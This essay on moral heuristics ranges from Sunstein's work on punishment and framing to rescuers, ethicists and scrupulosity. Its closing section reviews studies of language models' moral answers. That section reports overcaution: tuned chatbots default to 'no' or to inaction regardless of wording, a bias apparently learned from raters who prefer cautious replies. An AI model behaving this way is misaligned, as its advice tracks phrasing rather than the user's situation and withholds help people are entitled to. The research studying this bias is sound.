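Suppose a company can save $1 million by dumping waste, and inspectors catch half of the companies that do this. A $1 million fine would leave dumping profitable on average. The fine has to be above $2 million to deter it, whereas a little over $1 million would be enough if inspectors caught everyone.

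Sunstein, Kahneman and David Schkade gave people cases of corporate wrongdoing and varied the chance that it would be detected. That chance made no difference to the damages people awarded, even when the researchers drew attention to it. In a second experiment, strong majorities rejected decisions that used a low chance of detection as a reason to raise penalties, or a high chance as a reason to reduce them. People seem to set punishments by how outrageous the act was.

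In related research, people chose penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company produce something safer. In the other, a higher penalty would probably make the company stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both versions. In another experiment, people preferred to make a company clean up its own harmless waste rather than spend the same money cleaning up much more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

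The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that ignoring consequences can be sensible in a courtroom. Jurors know that their job is to decide what this defendant deserves, and that legislators are better placed to design incentives. Jurors also can't work out how much crime a larger fine would prevent from a single figure for the chance of detection. This is a good defence of people who award damages, but it works less well for the preference about waste, where people knew which option would make the public safer.

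### The same outcome in other words

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same outcome differently because of how it is described. In Kahneman and Amos Tversky's example, a disease will probably kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% of people chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

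McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants. Describing the same situation in terms of gains rather than losses shifted moral judgements by an average of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read each version. But small studies with weak results seem to be missing from journals, and suspiciously many published results only just reach statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies reduces the estimate to 0.22.

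If half of people would choose an option under one description, the first estimate implies that about 69% would choose it under the other, and the second implies about 59%. Both gaps are much smaller than the one in the original disease problem. The effect was not reliably smaller when no lives were at stake. As with the experiments on time pressure, we can't tell from these averages how many individuals the description sways.

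Some researchers also doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. A person who hears that 200 people will be saved may take this to mean at least 200, while "400 will die" sounds more final. She would then have a good reason to prefer the first. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to make this case for each experiment, and that framing effects still show unreliable judgement wherever the descriptions do match.

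### Harm as a means

Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) illustrates this with a case in which spilled bleach is about to ruin five rare books. Diverting the bleach towards one other book seems more acceptable than using somebody's beloved book to block it, though one book is lost either way.

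A meta-analysis of 101 studies with 24,058 participants found that people judge harm used as a means to an end more harshly than harm caused as a side effect. But much of the effect depended on physical contact, such as pushing someone. In studies where different people rated each kind of harm on a scale, the ratings differed by 0.99 standard deviations with contact and 0.41 without it.

A pair of trolley cases shows that the effect can be fragile without contact. In one, the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley will stop only if it hits a man on the loop. In the other, a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. One study found that 56% of people accepted diverting the trolley in the first case and 72% in the second. Two later studies found no difference between the cases, with 89% accepting it in both cases in one study and 77%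 in both cases in the other.

Feltz and May discuss several explanations. People may be reacting to violence, which typically involves both contact and using someone. Or contact might help them notice that someone is being used, much as opening one's eyes helps one see that an apple is red but isn't a reason to call it red. The second explanation is easier to reconcile with the principle, but the principle's defenders have usually assumed that people can recognise when someone is being used without such help.

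### Why a shortcut fails

A moral shortcut can fail because a cue is missing, because the environment has changed, or because the rule never served the person's values. These causes need different remedies.

A nurse on a busy ward may go first to whoever is crying out in pain. This usually leads her to someone who needs her, but a patient who is too ill to cry out gives her no such cue. Her values and her rule are both good, and a monitor with an alarm would fix most of the problem. People who ignore the number of birds may also lack a cue, since they see only one figure and have nothing to compare it with.

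Punishing out of outrage can fail because the environment has changed. In a small village, a fine hurts the person who did wrong. A large company may pay a court's fine by cutting wages or raising prices, which punishes people who did nothing wrong. The anger persists even though it no longer leads to the same result, much as stored values can outlive their reasons. The remedy here is to keep the response for individuals and treat companies differently.

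A manager who believes in hiring the best candidate may have learned from his first employer to distrust people with foreign accents. This rule never helped him find the best candidate, so its failure isn't due to a change in circumstances. Better information about each applicant might not help if he interprets it with the same prejudice, so he needs to give up the rule.

### What counts as an error

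Sunstein says people can identify some moral errors without agreeing on a moral theory. Framing is his best example, since hardly any theory would make the right choice depend on whether someone describes the same outcome as lives "saved" or "lost". Most of his other examples depend on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of laws matter, other things being equal. He thinks people with many different moral theories can accept this view.

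The legal scholar Matthew Adler objects that this standard is either too weak or not neutral. Someone can agree that consequences matter and still think proportionate punishment matters more. To prove her wrong, Sunstein would have to say that consequences often outweigh such principles, which is what she disputes.

The airbag dispute mentioned earlier involves a similar issue. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car. In 10,000 serious crashes, that choice would avoid one death caused by an airbag but lead to 99 more deaths overall.

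Sunstein calls this a clear mistake, because an airbag can't betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff reply that when a safety device kills someone, other people lose trust in manufacturers and feel more vulnerable, so it may be reasonable to accept some extra risk to avoid that. Sunstein answers that these harms exist only because people are averse to betrayal, so they can't justify the aversion. But harms that depend on people's attitudes can still be real, like the distress of someone who is afraid of flying. The stronger objection is that 99 lives is a lot to lose to avoid these harms.

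Ilana Ritov, one of the psychologists behind the vaccination experiments, thinks Sunstein's category is too broad. She agrees that anger can shape a punishment without people realising it. But she argues that someone may also refuse to destroy one species to save five, knowing what will happen, because they believe they must never destroy a species. That person has considered the question and applied a rule they accept, rather than accidentally answering an easier question. Sunstein replies that people can consciously hold a rule that is still only a rough guide, and points to evidence that they hold such absolute values less firmly when they think about trade-offs. They may have discovered what they really value or given in to pressure.

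Gigerenzer, by contrast, considers a heuristic rational or irrational only in relation to the environment where people use it. A rule that sometimes goes wrong may still be the best available, since people's own calculations may be less reliable. Experimenters who invent unusual cases will find the rule's failures. Sunstein accepts much of this. He claims only that particular answers are wrong, not that people would be better off without moral heuristics.

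Sunstein and Gigerenzer disagree mainly about what to compare a heuristic with. Sunstein compares it with the best answer in a single case, while Gigerenzer compares it with other methods over many cases. Gigerenzer's approach is more useful for deciding which heuristics to keep. But it still needs a measure of success, and in morality, unlike in investment, that measure has to come from someone's values.

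### Mistakes people would admit

The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggest calling a moral judgement an error if the person who made it would reject what influenced it. In an experiment they describe, people blamed a murderer less if he tripped on his way to attack his victim and stabbed him by accident than if he stabbed him as planned. When the researchers asked for the most rational answer possible, people judged the two cases equally bad.

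The same response can be an error for one person and not for another. Tetlock and colleagues asked managers about an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers judged him more harshly when the consequences were severe. When the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, whereas the conservatives thought it right to take the consequences into account.

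By this test, framing is the most convincing example of a moral shortcut going wrong. Few people would defend choosing a different programme just because it was worded differently, and someone who changes one of her answers after comparing the descriptions has admitted that it was wrong. But people often need help to notice the inconsistency. In the experiments that McDonald and colleagues pooled, the effect was also present when each person saw both versions at some point. It was 0.67 standard deviations, on a measure that isn't directly comparable with the 0.50 found when separate groups saw different versions.

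Neglecting numbers is often this kind of error too. People who evaluate a small and a large quantity together tend to give more weight to the difference than people who see only one, which suggests that they think the difference matters. But correcting the error won't necessarily do more good. When Small and colleagues told participants about the identified victim effect, the participants gave less to Rokia, the identified victim, but no more to the anonymous victims.

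Punishment is harder to classify as an error. People often say they punish to deter crime, but the punishments they choose depend on how serious the offence is. If deterrence is their real aim, they are making a mistake. But when Sunstein and his colleagues spelled out penalties based on deterrence, strong majorities rejected them, so many people may be wrong about why they punish but content with the punishments they choose.

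Researchers often can't call omission bias an error by the rules people endorse, because it persists when people are aware of it, according to Baron and Ritov. They call it a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals. A father whose only goal is to keep his daughter alive is therefore wrong to refuse a vaccine when going without it is riskier. If he also believes that killing her would be worse than failing to save her, his refusal may follow from his values. In experiments on punishment, many people said that harmful acts and omissions deserved the same treatment, while others defended a difference, and their behaviour correlated with these views.

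A person who accepts the principle that it is wrong to harm someone as a means to an end isn't mistaken to follow it. But if she objects to pushing a man and not to dropping him through a trapdoor, she may find on reflection that she was reacting to the push rather than to his being used as a means.

### Is deontology a heuristic?

In 2013, Sunstein considered the much more ambitious claim that only consequences ultimately matter, and that deontology as a whole is a heuristic for producing good ones. On this view, rules against torture, killing and censorship usually make people better off, so people come to feel that such acts are wrong in themselves. Philosophers then construct theories to justify that feeling. If this is right, the strong intuitions that deontologists use as evidence against utilitarianism would be weak evidence, because people would have them even if utilitarianism were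 true.

This argument relies partly on research that links deontological judgements to quick, emotional thinking. The pooled experiments on time pressure and distraction have since weakened that evidence.

Even if the psychology were right, a deontologist could reply that it doesn't show which moral judgements are correct. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that before we can dismiss an intuition for responding to a factor such as physical contact, we must decide that the factor is morally irrelevant. That is a moral judgement, which brain scans can't supply. It rests on intuition, as does the utilitarian's belief that suffering is bad. If deontological judgements are doubtful because they come from quick thinking, that belief is doubtful too.

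A deontologist can also reverse Sunstein's argument. Perhaps the duty to respect people is what really matters, and "do whatever produces the most good" is a convenient rule that usually leads us to respect them but fails when framing an innocent man would prevent a riot. The experiments don't favour Sunstein's version over this one.

Sunstein says the research may give people a reason to re-examine their firmest intuitions, but he concedes that showing deontology to be mistaken would take a moral argument, not a psychological one.

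## Evidence from daily life, professional decisions and patients

Most people rarely face cases like the vaccine or the airbag that sometimes kills. How useful a shortcut is to them depends more on how often they face ordinary moral questions, and on what they do in real situations rather than written dilemmas.

### How often moral questions come up

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done something moral or immoral, been the target of such an act, witnessed one or heard about one. They reported such an event in 28.9% of 13,240 responses. About half of the events concerned care or harm.

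The signals came between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. If the answers are typical, people encounter a moral event in about three and a half of those twelve hours, or nearly 1,300 hours a year. Any one rule covers only a few of these events. If a rule about lending money applied to one in fifty, it would come up about 25 times a year. If it broke even by the 35th decision, as in the earlier calculation, that would take nearly a year and a half. It would probably take longer, because many of the events were things other people did, which may not have called for any decision.

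Asking people about morality five times a day may also make them notice more of it. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) instead used an app that recorded short snippets of sound as 542 Americans went about their days. Research assistants found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 transcripts. When other people estimated how much of their own conversation touched on morality, the average answer was 21.5%. Atari and colleagues suggest that people overestimate partly because a few striking examples come to mind easily.

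But conversation is poor evidence of how often people act on their values. A receptionist who logs a lost umbrella without deliberating won't mention it over dinner, and she might not report it in a researcher's app either. Studies of conversation and of app reports are both likely to miss the cases where a moral shortcut works most smoothly.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something bad later, and less likely to do another good thing. If people had a fixed response to each kind of situation, what they did earlier shouldn't matter. Perhaps some felt they had done their share.

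People do sometimes stop to wonder whether they acted wrongly. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", users describe something they did and ask strangers to judge it. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, used machine learning to sort 369,161 of these posts into 29 types of dilemma. A post could fit several types. The most common type, found in 44% of posts, was doing something that a friend, partner or relative disapproved of. Another 24% involved not doing what such a person expected, and 9% involved a broken promise. The common types were much the same when a representative sample of 510 Americans described a time they had worried about being in the wrong.

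The posts aren't evidence of how often such doubts arise, but they suggest which situations ready answers don't cover. For example, a woman can't work out from "Keep your promises" whether she may skip her sister's third baby shower. Readers were fairly lenient when people failed to do what someone expected. On average, 24% of verdicts on these posts condemned the person, compared with 31% across all posts. Some of the writers' worry was probably unnecessary, although readers were judging from the writers' own accounts.

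### Rescuers

Someone who sees a stranger trapped in a burning car has probably never had to decide whether to attempt such a rescue, and she may die if she tries. One might expect her to deliberate about this if people deliberate about anything.

Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, collected press interviews with 51 recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which honours civilians who risk their lives for others. They extracted the passages in which the rescuers explained their decisions. Online participants rated these passages from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). They also rated statements from other people about times when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well.

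The rescuers' statements averaged 2.6, close to the 2.8 for statements about intuition and far from the 6.2 for statements about reasoning. All but four fell on the intuitive side of the scale. Christine Marty, a student who saved a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

To check whether the rescuers simply had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read about the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. The typical estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and rescuers who were thought to have longer didn't sound more deliberate. But these people were reading a summary in safety, and the rescuers themselves may not have known how much time they had.

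Rand and Epstein explain the rescues by the social heuristics hypothesis, the idea that habits of helping carry over from daily life. Laboratory tests of this idea have had mixed results, and the interviews can't show where the rescuers' responses came from. But in *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, a man who stepped in during the London Bridge terror attack of 2019 recalls that he taught himself, while growing up in South Africa, to override his fear when someone else needed help. He admits that this has sometimes got him into trouble.

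All this testimony comes from memory, and strong emotion may have distorted it. Rescuers may also say they acted without thinking because they want to seem modest, or because they know that people trust helpers who don't stop to calculate. Another man who intervened at London Bridge told a parole board considering his early release that his actions were "more instinctive and selfless" than an attack he had committed years earlier. He may well have been right, but he also had an interest in describing them that way.

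The more serious problem is that the medal goes only to people who acted. Bystanders who didn't help may have decided just as quickly, and rescuers who died couldn't be interviewed. So the study can't show that intuition makes people braver, or that rescuers would generally endorse the risk they took. A fast decision also doesn't mean that the rescuer overlooked the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who was stabbed when he confronted a man attacking a girl in a bakery, attributed his reaction to instinct, but he also remembered thinking that the man could kill him.

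### Who should get the kidney

People deciding who should receive a donated kidney have more time to think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans, members of the public rather than doctors, to imagine helping a hospital committee set its rules. The participants compared pairs of patients on six facts: the years of life each would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

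In one pair, patient A would gain about five more years of life, had one more dependent and was a normal weight. Patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen participants chose A, and three of them explained their choice in quite different ways:

- One ignored waiting time and working hours, and found that everything else favoured A.
- One gave A three points and B two, and also counted dependents and years of life for more than the rest.
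- One thought that two years of waiting was too small a difference to matter, and decided by years of life.

Some participants also simplified individual facts. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two.

In a harder pair, A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant couldn't decide and fell back on years gained. Another felt that the other considerations cancelled out and decided by the waiting list.

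These rules made the choices manageable, but participants probably didn't have them ready beforehand, since few people have rules for deciding who should get a kidney. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what mattered while explaining themselves. One said that working hours shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Many said they had weighed the facts by importance, but they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them. Participants also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

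So a moral rule that someone states may be a stored value, a conclusion she has just reached or a justification for a choice she made some other way. Asking her again a few weeks later, about new patients, would help tell these apart. Keswani and colleagues didn't do this, and they used only three pairs. They chose two of the pairs because people in earlier research often answered them differently on different occasions, so people's rules might have looked more stable in easier cases.

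The researchers are interested in software that predicts moral judgements. Such software often gives each fact a fixed weight, so it can't represent someone who ignores a difference until it is large enough.

American hospitals allocate kidneys under policies written by a national network, so the network's deliberation guides many later transplants and hospitals don't have to repeat it for each kidney. A policy can save distress as well as time. One participant liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer, because then nobody would need to feel guilty about the patient who didn't get the kidney.

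### Ethics professors

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews 18 measures of whether ethicists, who reflect on morality for a living, behave better than their colleagues, as they should if reflection improves people's habits. Ethicists didn't differ significantly from the comparison groups on 15 of the measures. The results for two measures of charity depended on the comparison group, and one measure suggested that ethicists behave worse, since ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Averaged over 17 of the measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

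Some of the results come from a survey of 573 professors, which Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, combined with direct observation:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think it is bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
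| Answered emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists, other philosophers and other professors differed far more in their views on eating meat than in what they ate at dinner. A professor can conclude that eating beef is wrong and still order it that evening, because seeing the menu prompts an old habit that her reasoning hasn't changed. Some ethicists seem to have changed the habit, since 27% reported never eating mammals, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. But across all the issues, ethicists were no more likely than the others to act on their stated views.

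People may not notice when their behavior falls short of what they claim. BioEdge (2025) reports that professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered only 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent.

These studies compare professions, so they don't directly compare people who deliberate with people who don't. An ethicist may study whether moral facts exist and think no more than a chemist does about whether to answer an email. Some of the norms are also debatable, such as the duty to join a professional society. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose behaviors that were easy to count, so they didn't measure, for example, how gently people speak to their children. Other researchers have since surveyed professors in German-speaking countries and China and found broadly the same pattern, with vegetarianism again a partial exception.

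### Deciding without the usual feelings

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps connect people's decisions with their emotions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes asking a patient with damage to this region to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of a half-hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

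Damasio thinks feelings normally cut deliberation short by marking some options as good or bad. If so, a person without these feelings might get stuck on small moral questions, such as whether to mention that a colleague left early.

With moral dilemmas, however, these patients are more willing than other people to endorse harming one person to save several. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported this in 2007, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two more studies with the same result. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they also decide faster and show weaker skin responses, a sign of less emotion. These differences appear only in dilemmas where the patients would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves.

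Similar damage therefore seems to slow down a trivial choice and speed up a terrible one. One possible explanation is that most people have to overcome an aversion to pushing the man off the footbridge. Without that aversion, comparing five lives with one is easy. Two appointment dates differ very little, so a person who has no feeling favoring either can keep weighing them for a long time. This explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence that damage slows trivial choices is an anecdote.

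The patients don't simply lack emotion, either. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that they rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people, which looks like too much anger. According to *How does morality work in the brain?*, they also have trouble representing the abstract consequences of their decisions, and tend to judge actions by outcome rather than by intention. They might judge a man who tried and failed to poison a colleague less harshly than most people would. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, perhaps because these children never acquire responses that an adult patient had already learned.

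Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember events and imagine scenes, has the opposite effect on moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and showed more emotional arousal. Perhaps they can't easily picture the five survivors, so they respond only to their horror at the act.

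A lesion therefore affects more than a person's moral shortcuts, so her decision times can't measure how much effort deliberation takes without them. If she answers a dilemma quickly, she may have lost her aversion to the act, or she may no longer see what makes the case difficult. The dilemmas are also imaginary, and nobody knows what these patients would do if they faced real ones.

### Checking without end

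People with scrupulosity have strong moral feelings but can't trust them to settle whether they have done wrong. *The forbidden fruit* (Ferreira, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) describes scrupulosity as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the person ultimately fears a religious or moral consequence. A woman with the condition might apologise to a friend for the same remark every day for a week, or go back to a shop several times to make sure she paid for an apple. She has no doubt that stealing is wrong, but she can't stop checking whether she has done it.

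Railton argued that people rely on standing dispositions to decide how long to think about a question. Scrupulosity seems to disrupt these dispositions, and Damasio's patient may have lost them too. More reasoning is unlikely to help the woman who doubted the receipt, because she can doubt each new reassurance just as easily.

About 2% of adults have OCD, according to *From Doubt to Direction*, and *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder with a Religious Focus* gives a lifetime rate of 1–3%. Only some of them have scrupulosity. Psychiatrists often use an hour a day as a guide to whether symptoms take up enough time for a diagnosis. That adds up to 365 hours a year, compared with the one hour the woman needed to settle her policy on charity appeals.

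The extra checking doesn't seem to bring people closer to their own values. *Starvation in obsessive–compulsive disorder due to scrupulosity* (Sharma, Kumar and Sharma, 2006) describes a patient who kept religious fasts until he was emaciated and bedridden. Few believers would say on reflection that their faith requires this, and he might well have rejected the idea himself when he was healthy.

The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, has patients face the thing they fear without performing the ritual. The woman would leave the shop once and not go back, however uneasy she felt. She would be practising leaving open the question of whether she paid, rather than being given a better argument that she did. The treatment helps many people with OCD, but there is much less evidence about scrupulosity in particular, and *From Doubt to Direction* calls the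 research on young people scant.

The hours people lose to scrupulosity include dread, prayer and requests for reassurance, and much of the thinking repeats the same check instead of weighing anything new, so they are a poor measure of how much time moral deliberation takes. Someone who fears germs can lose just as many hours to washing, with no moral question involved. To measure the time deliberation itself takes, researchers could give healthy people an unfamiliar kind of moral decision, such as the choice between kidney patients, and time them over several weeks as it became routine.

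## Tests of moral shortcuts in language models

Much of a language model's deliberation is text that researchers can read and count, unlike a person's deliberation, which they can time but not see. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model that sets out the arguments before answering uses more tokens, time and money than one that answers at once. An immediate answer depends on what the model learned in training.

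### How training compiles values

A model's answers depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training. Developers can show the model examples of good responses, steer it towards responses that people rate highly, or start from written principles. Levine and colleagues describe one method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses using a written constitution. Developers train the model on the revised responses, then score new ones against the constitution and train it on the scores.

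Training compiles values in the sense that it instils them before anyone uses the model. Afterwards the model can refuse in one sentence to help with a fraud without rereading the constitution, as Mill's sailors used the almanac without doing any astronomy. The refusal takes no more computation than any other sentence of that length.

Developers can't read a list of rules in a model's weights as they could in an almanac, so they mostly have to test the model to find out what it has learned. Levine and colleagues liken training on examples and ratings to working from precedents, since the model learns to treat a new case like the most similar old ones.

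Developers can instead train a model to reason in writing about a set of guidelines before each response. According to Levine and colleagues, this makes models more helpful and less harmful, but it adds text to every response. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about whatever principles they are given at the time of use, including ones absent from training. In tests of five models on unfamiliar principles, responses from the trained versions won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with those from models that were only given the principles as instructions. Against models that were also told to reflect on the principles, the trained versions won 66.8% to 86.9%.

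That training teaches the model to apply principles but not the principles themselves, so a hospital could change its guidelines without retraining the model. However, the model would have to reason about the guidelines every time it applied them.

### Four ways to prompt a model

Levine and colleagues tested how much reasoning moral decisions need. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit, and only to whoever broke it. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would help everyone involved, including the person it protects, who would presumably agree if anyone could ask. Four commercial models judged the cases under four kinds of instruction:

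| Instruction | Length of output | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just give a decision | Very short | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate |
| Identify the relevant rules and apply them | Short | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy |
| Simulate a negotiation between the people affected | Longest | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Consider how unusual the case is and what is at stake, then choose rules or negotiation | In between | Nearly perfect | In between |

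With the last instruction, models mostly used rules for easy cases and more often simulated a negotiation for hard ones, as they should under the theory of resource-rational contractualism. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most.

However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases the correct answer was whatever the people affected would agree to. So models instructed to simulate a negotiation were given the method that defined the right answer. Someone who thinks a protected file should stay closed unless its owner has actually given permission would mark many of those answers wrong. The experiment shows that models can change method when told to and can often recognise cases where a simple rule conflicts with an imagined agreement, but it doesn't show that imagined agreement is the more accurate guide to morality.

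How many tokens an agent saves also depends on how common hard cases are. Suppose, with invented figures, that applying a rule takes 100 tokens, simulating a negotiation takes 600, and choosing between them takes 50. If half of all cases are hard, as in the experiment, an agent that always chooses correctly uses 400 tokens on average, a third less than if it always negotiated. If one case in fifty is hard, it uses 160, almost three-quarters less. But rare hard cases may also be easier to miss, and Levine and colleagues say that researchers still need to test cases representative of those agents meet in practice.

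### Answering "no" to both questions

When a model gives a decision without deliberating, it relies on its compiled values, which can have odd faults. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my sister that her husband is cheating?" and it says no. If it would also have said no to "Should I keep it from my sister?", its advice depends on how she worded the question.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people, usually endorsing inaction over action. Two later studies in the paper, with 474 and 491 people, found the same bias, including in everyday dilemmas adapted from the "Am I the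 Asshole?" forum. They also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however a question was worded.

The models' answers differed greatly from people's. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Switching between opposite wordings of the forum dilemmas changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7.

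To look for the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). So tuning in general doesn't seem to cause the biases. Perhaps people who rate chatbot responses prefer cautious ones, and "no" or "do nothing" often sounds cautious. Even if each rating is reasonable, together they could teach the model to prefer the word "no".

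This comparison covered one family of models, and an untuned model may answer more erratically, which could hide a bias. But other researchers have found the preference for "no" outside moral dilemmas. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" in English survey questions increased negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' morality don't hold up.

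### Do newer models still do it?

Later tests have covered more models and more dilemmas. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of 218 scenarios. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word. In the other version, the friend will go ahead unless the driver stops him. A model that answers "no" in both cases leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second, so its advice follows the default rather than any view about the deer. Here are the results for eight of the 13 models:

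| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
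| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

Larger models in the same family did better. A low rate of omission bias isn't enough, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low rate but often recommended stepping in whatever the default was. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios where simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Across the whole pool of 657 scenarios, the eight models in their main analysis showed a little over half as much omission bias.

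The design also cannot distinguish an omission bias from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making models reason before answering. Asking them to think step by step, or to state a moral principle before addressing the question, reduced the average bias. The bias increased when models gave a tentative answer, argued for the opposite and then answered again, or when they imagined the version with the opposite default. For the smaller Gemma model, the bias rate fell from 55% to 9.6% with step-by-step reasoning and rose to 81.2% when it argued against its own tentative answer.

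Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" may then rationalise it. Something similar happened to the advisors who saw their commission before the evidence. Deliberation doesn't reliably correct a bad stored response that comes first. Some of the improvement was also spurious, because the same Gemma model answered "yes" to both versions 23.4% of the time after step-by-step reasoning, up from 0.9%.

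Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes by asking ten more recent models about 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, and collected 1.35 million answers. The forms differed in whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the cost-benefit option 91 percentage points less often when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to the order of the answers, though some of this model's answers were unusable.

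GPT-5.6 Luna had a less obvious bias. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" made almost no difference to its yes-or-no answers, so a simple test would have missed the bias. But when the answers were neutral labels, it favoured whichever label meant "yes", by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22. Every model showed at least one bias of this kind, though Claude Opus 5 had only small ones when it reasoned at full length.

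The biases mattered most in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. When models explained in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of their responses contained a clear decision, and those decisions largely matched the models' ratings of each option on a scale. So the models seem to have fairly stable moral views that the yes-or-no format distorts. That is reassuring about what they learned in training, but the distortion would still cause trouble in a system that checks each action by asking a model for a bare "yes" or "no".

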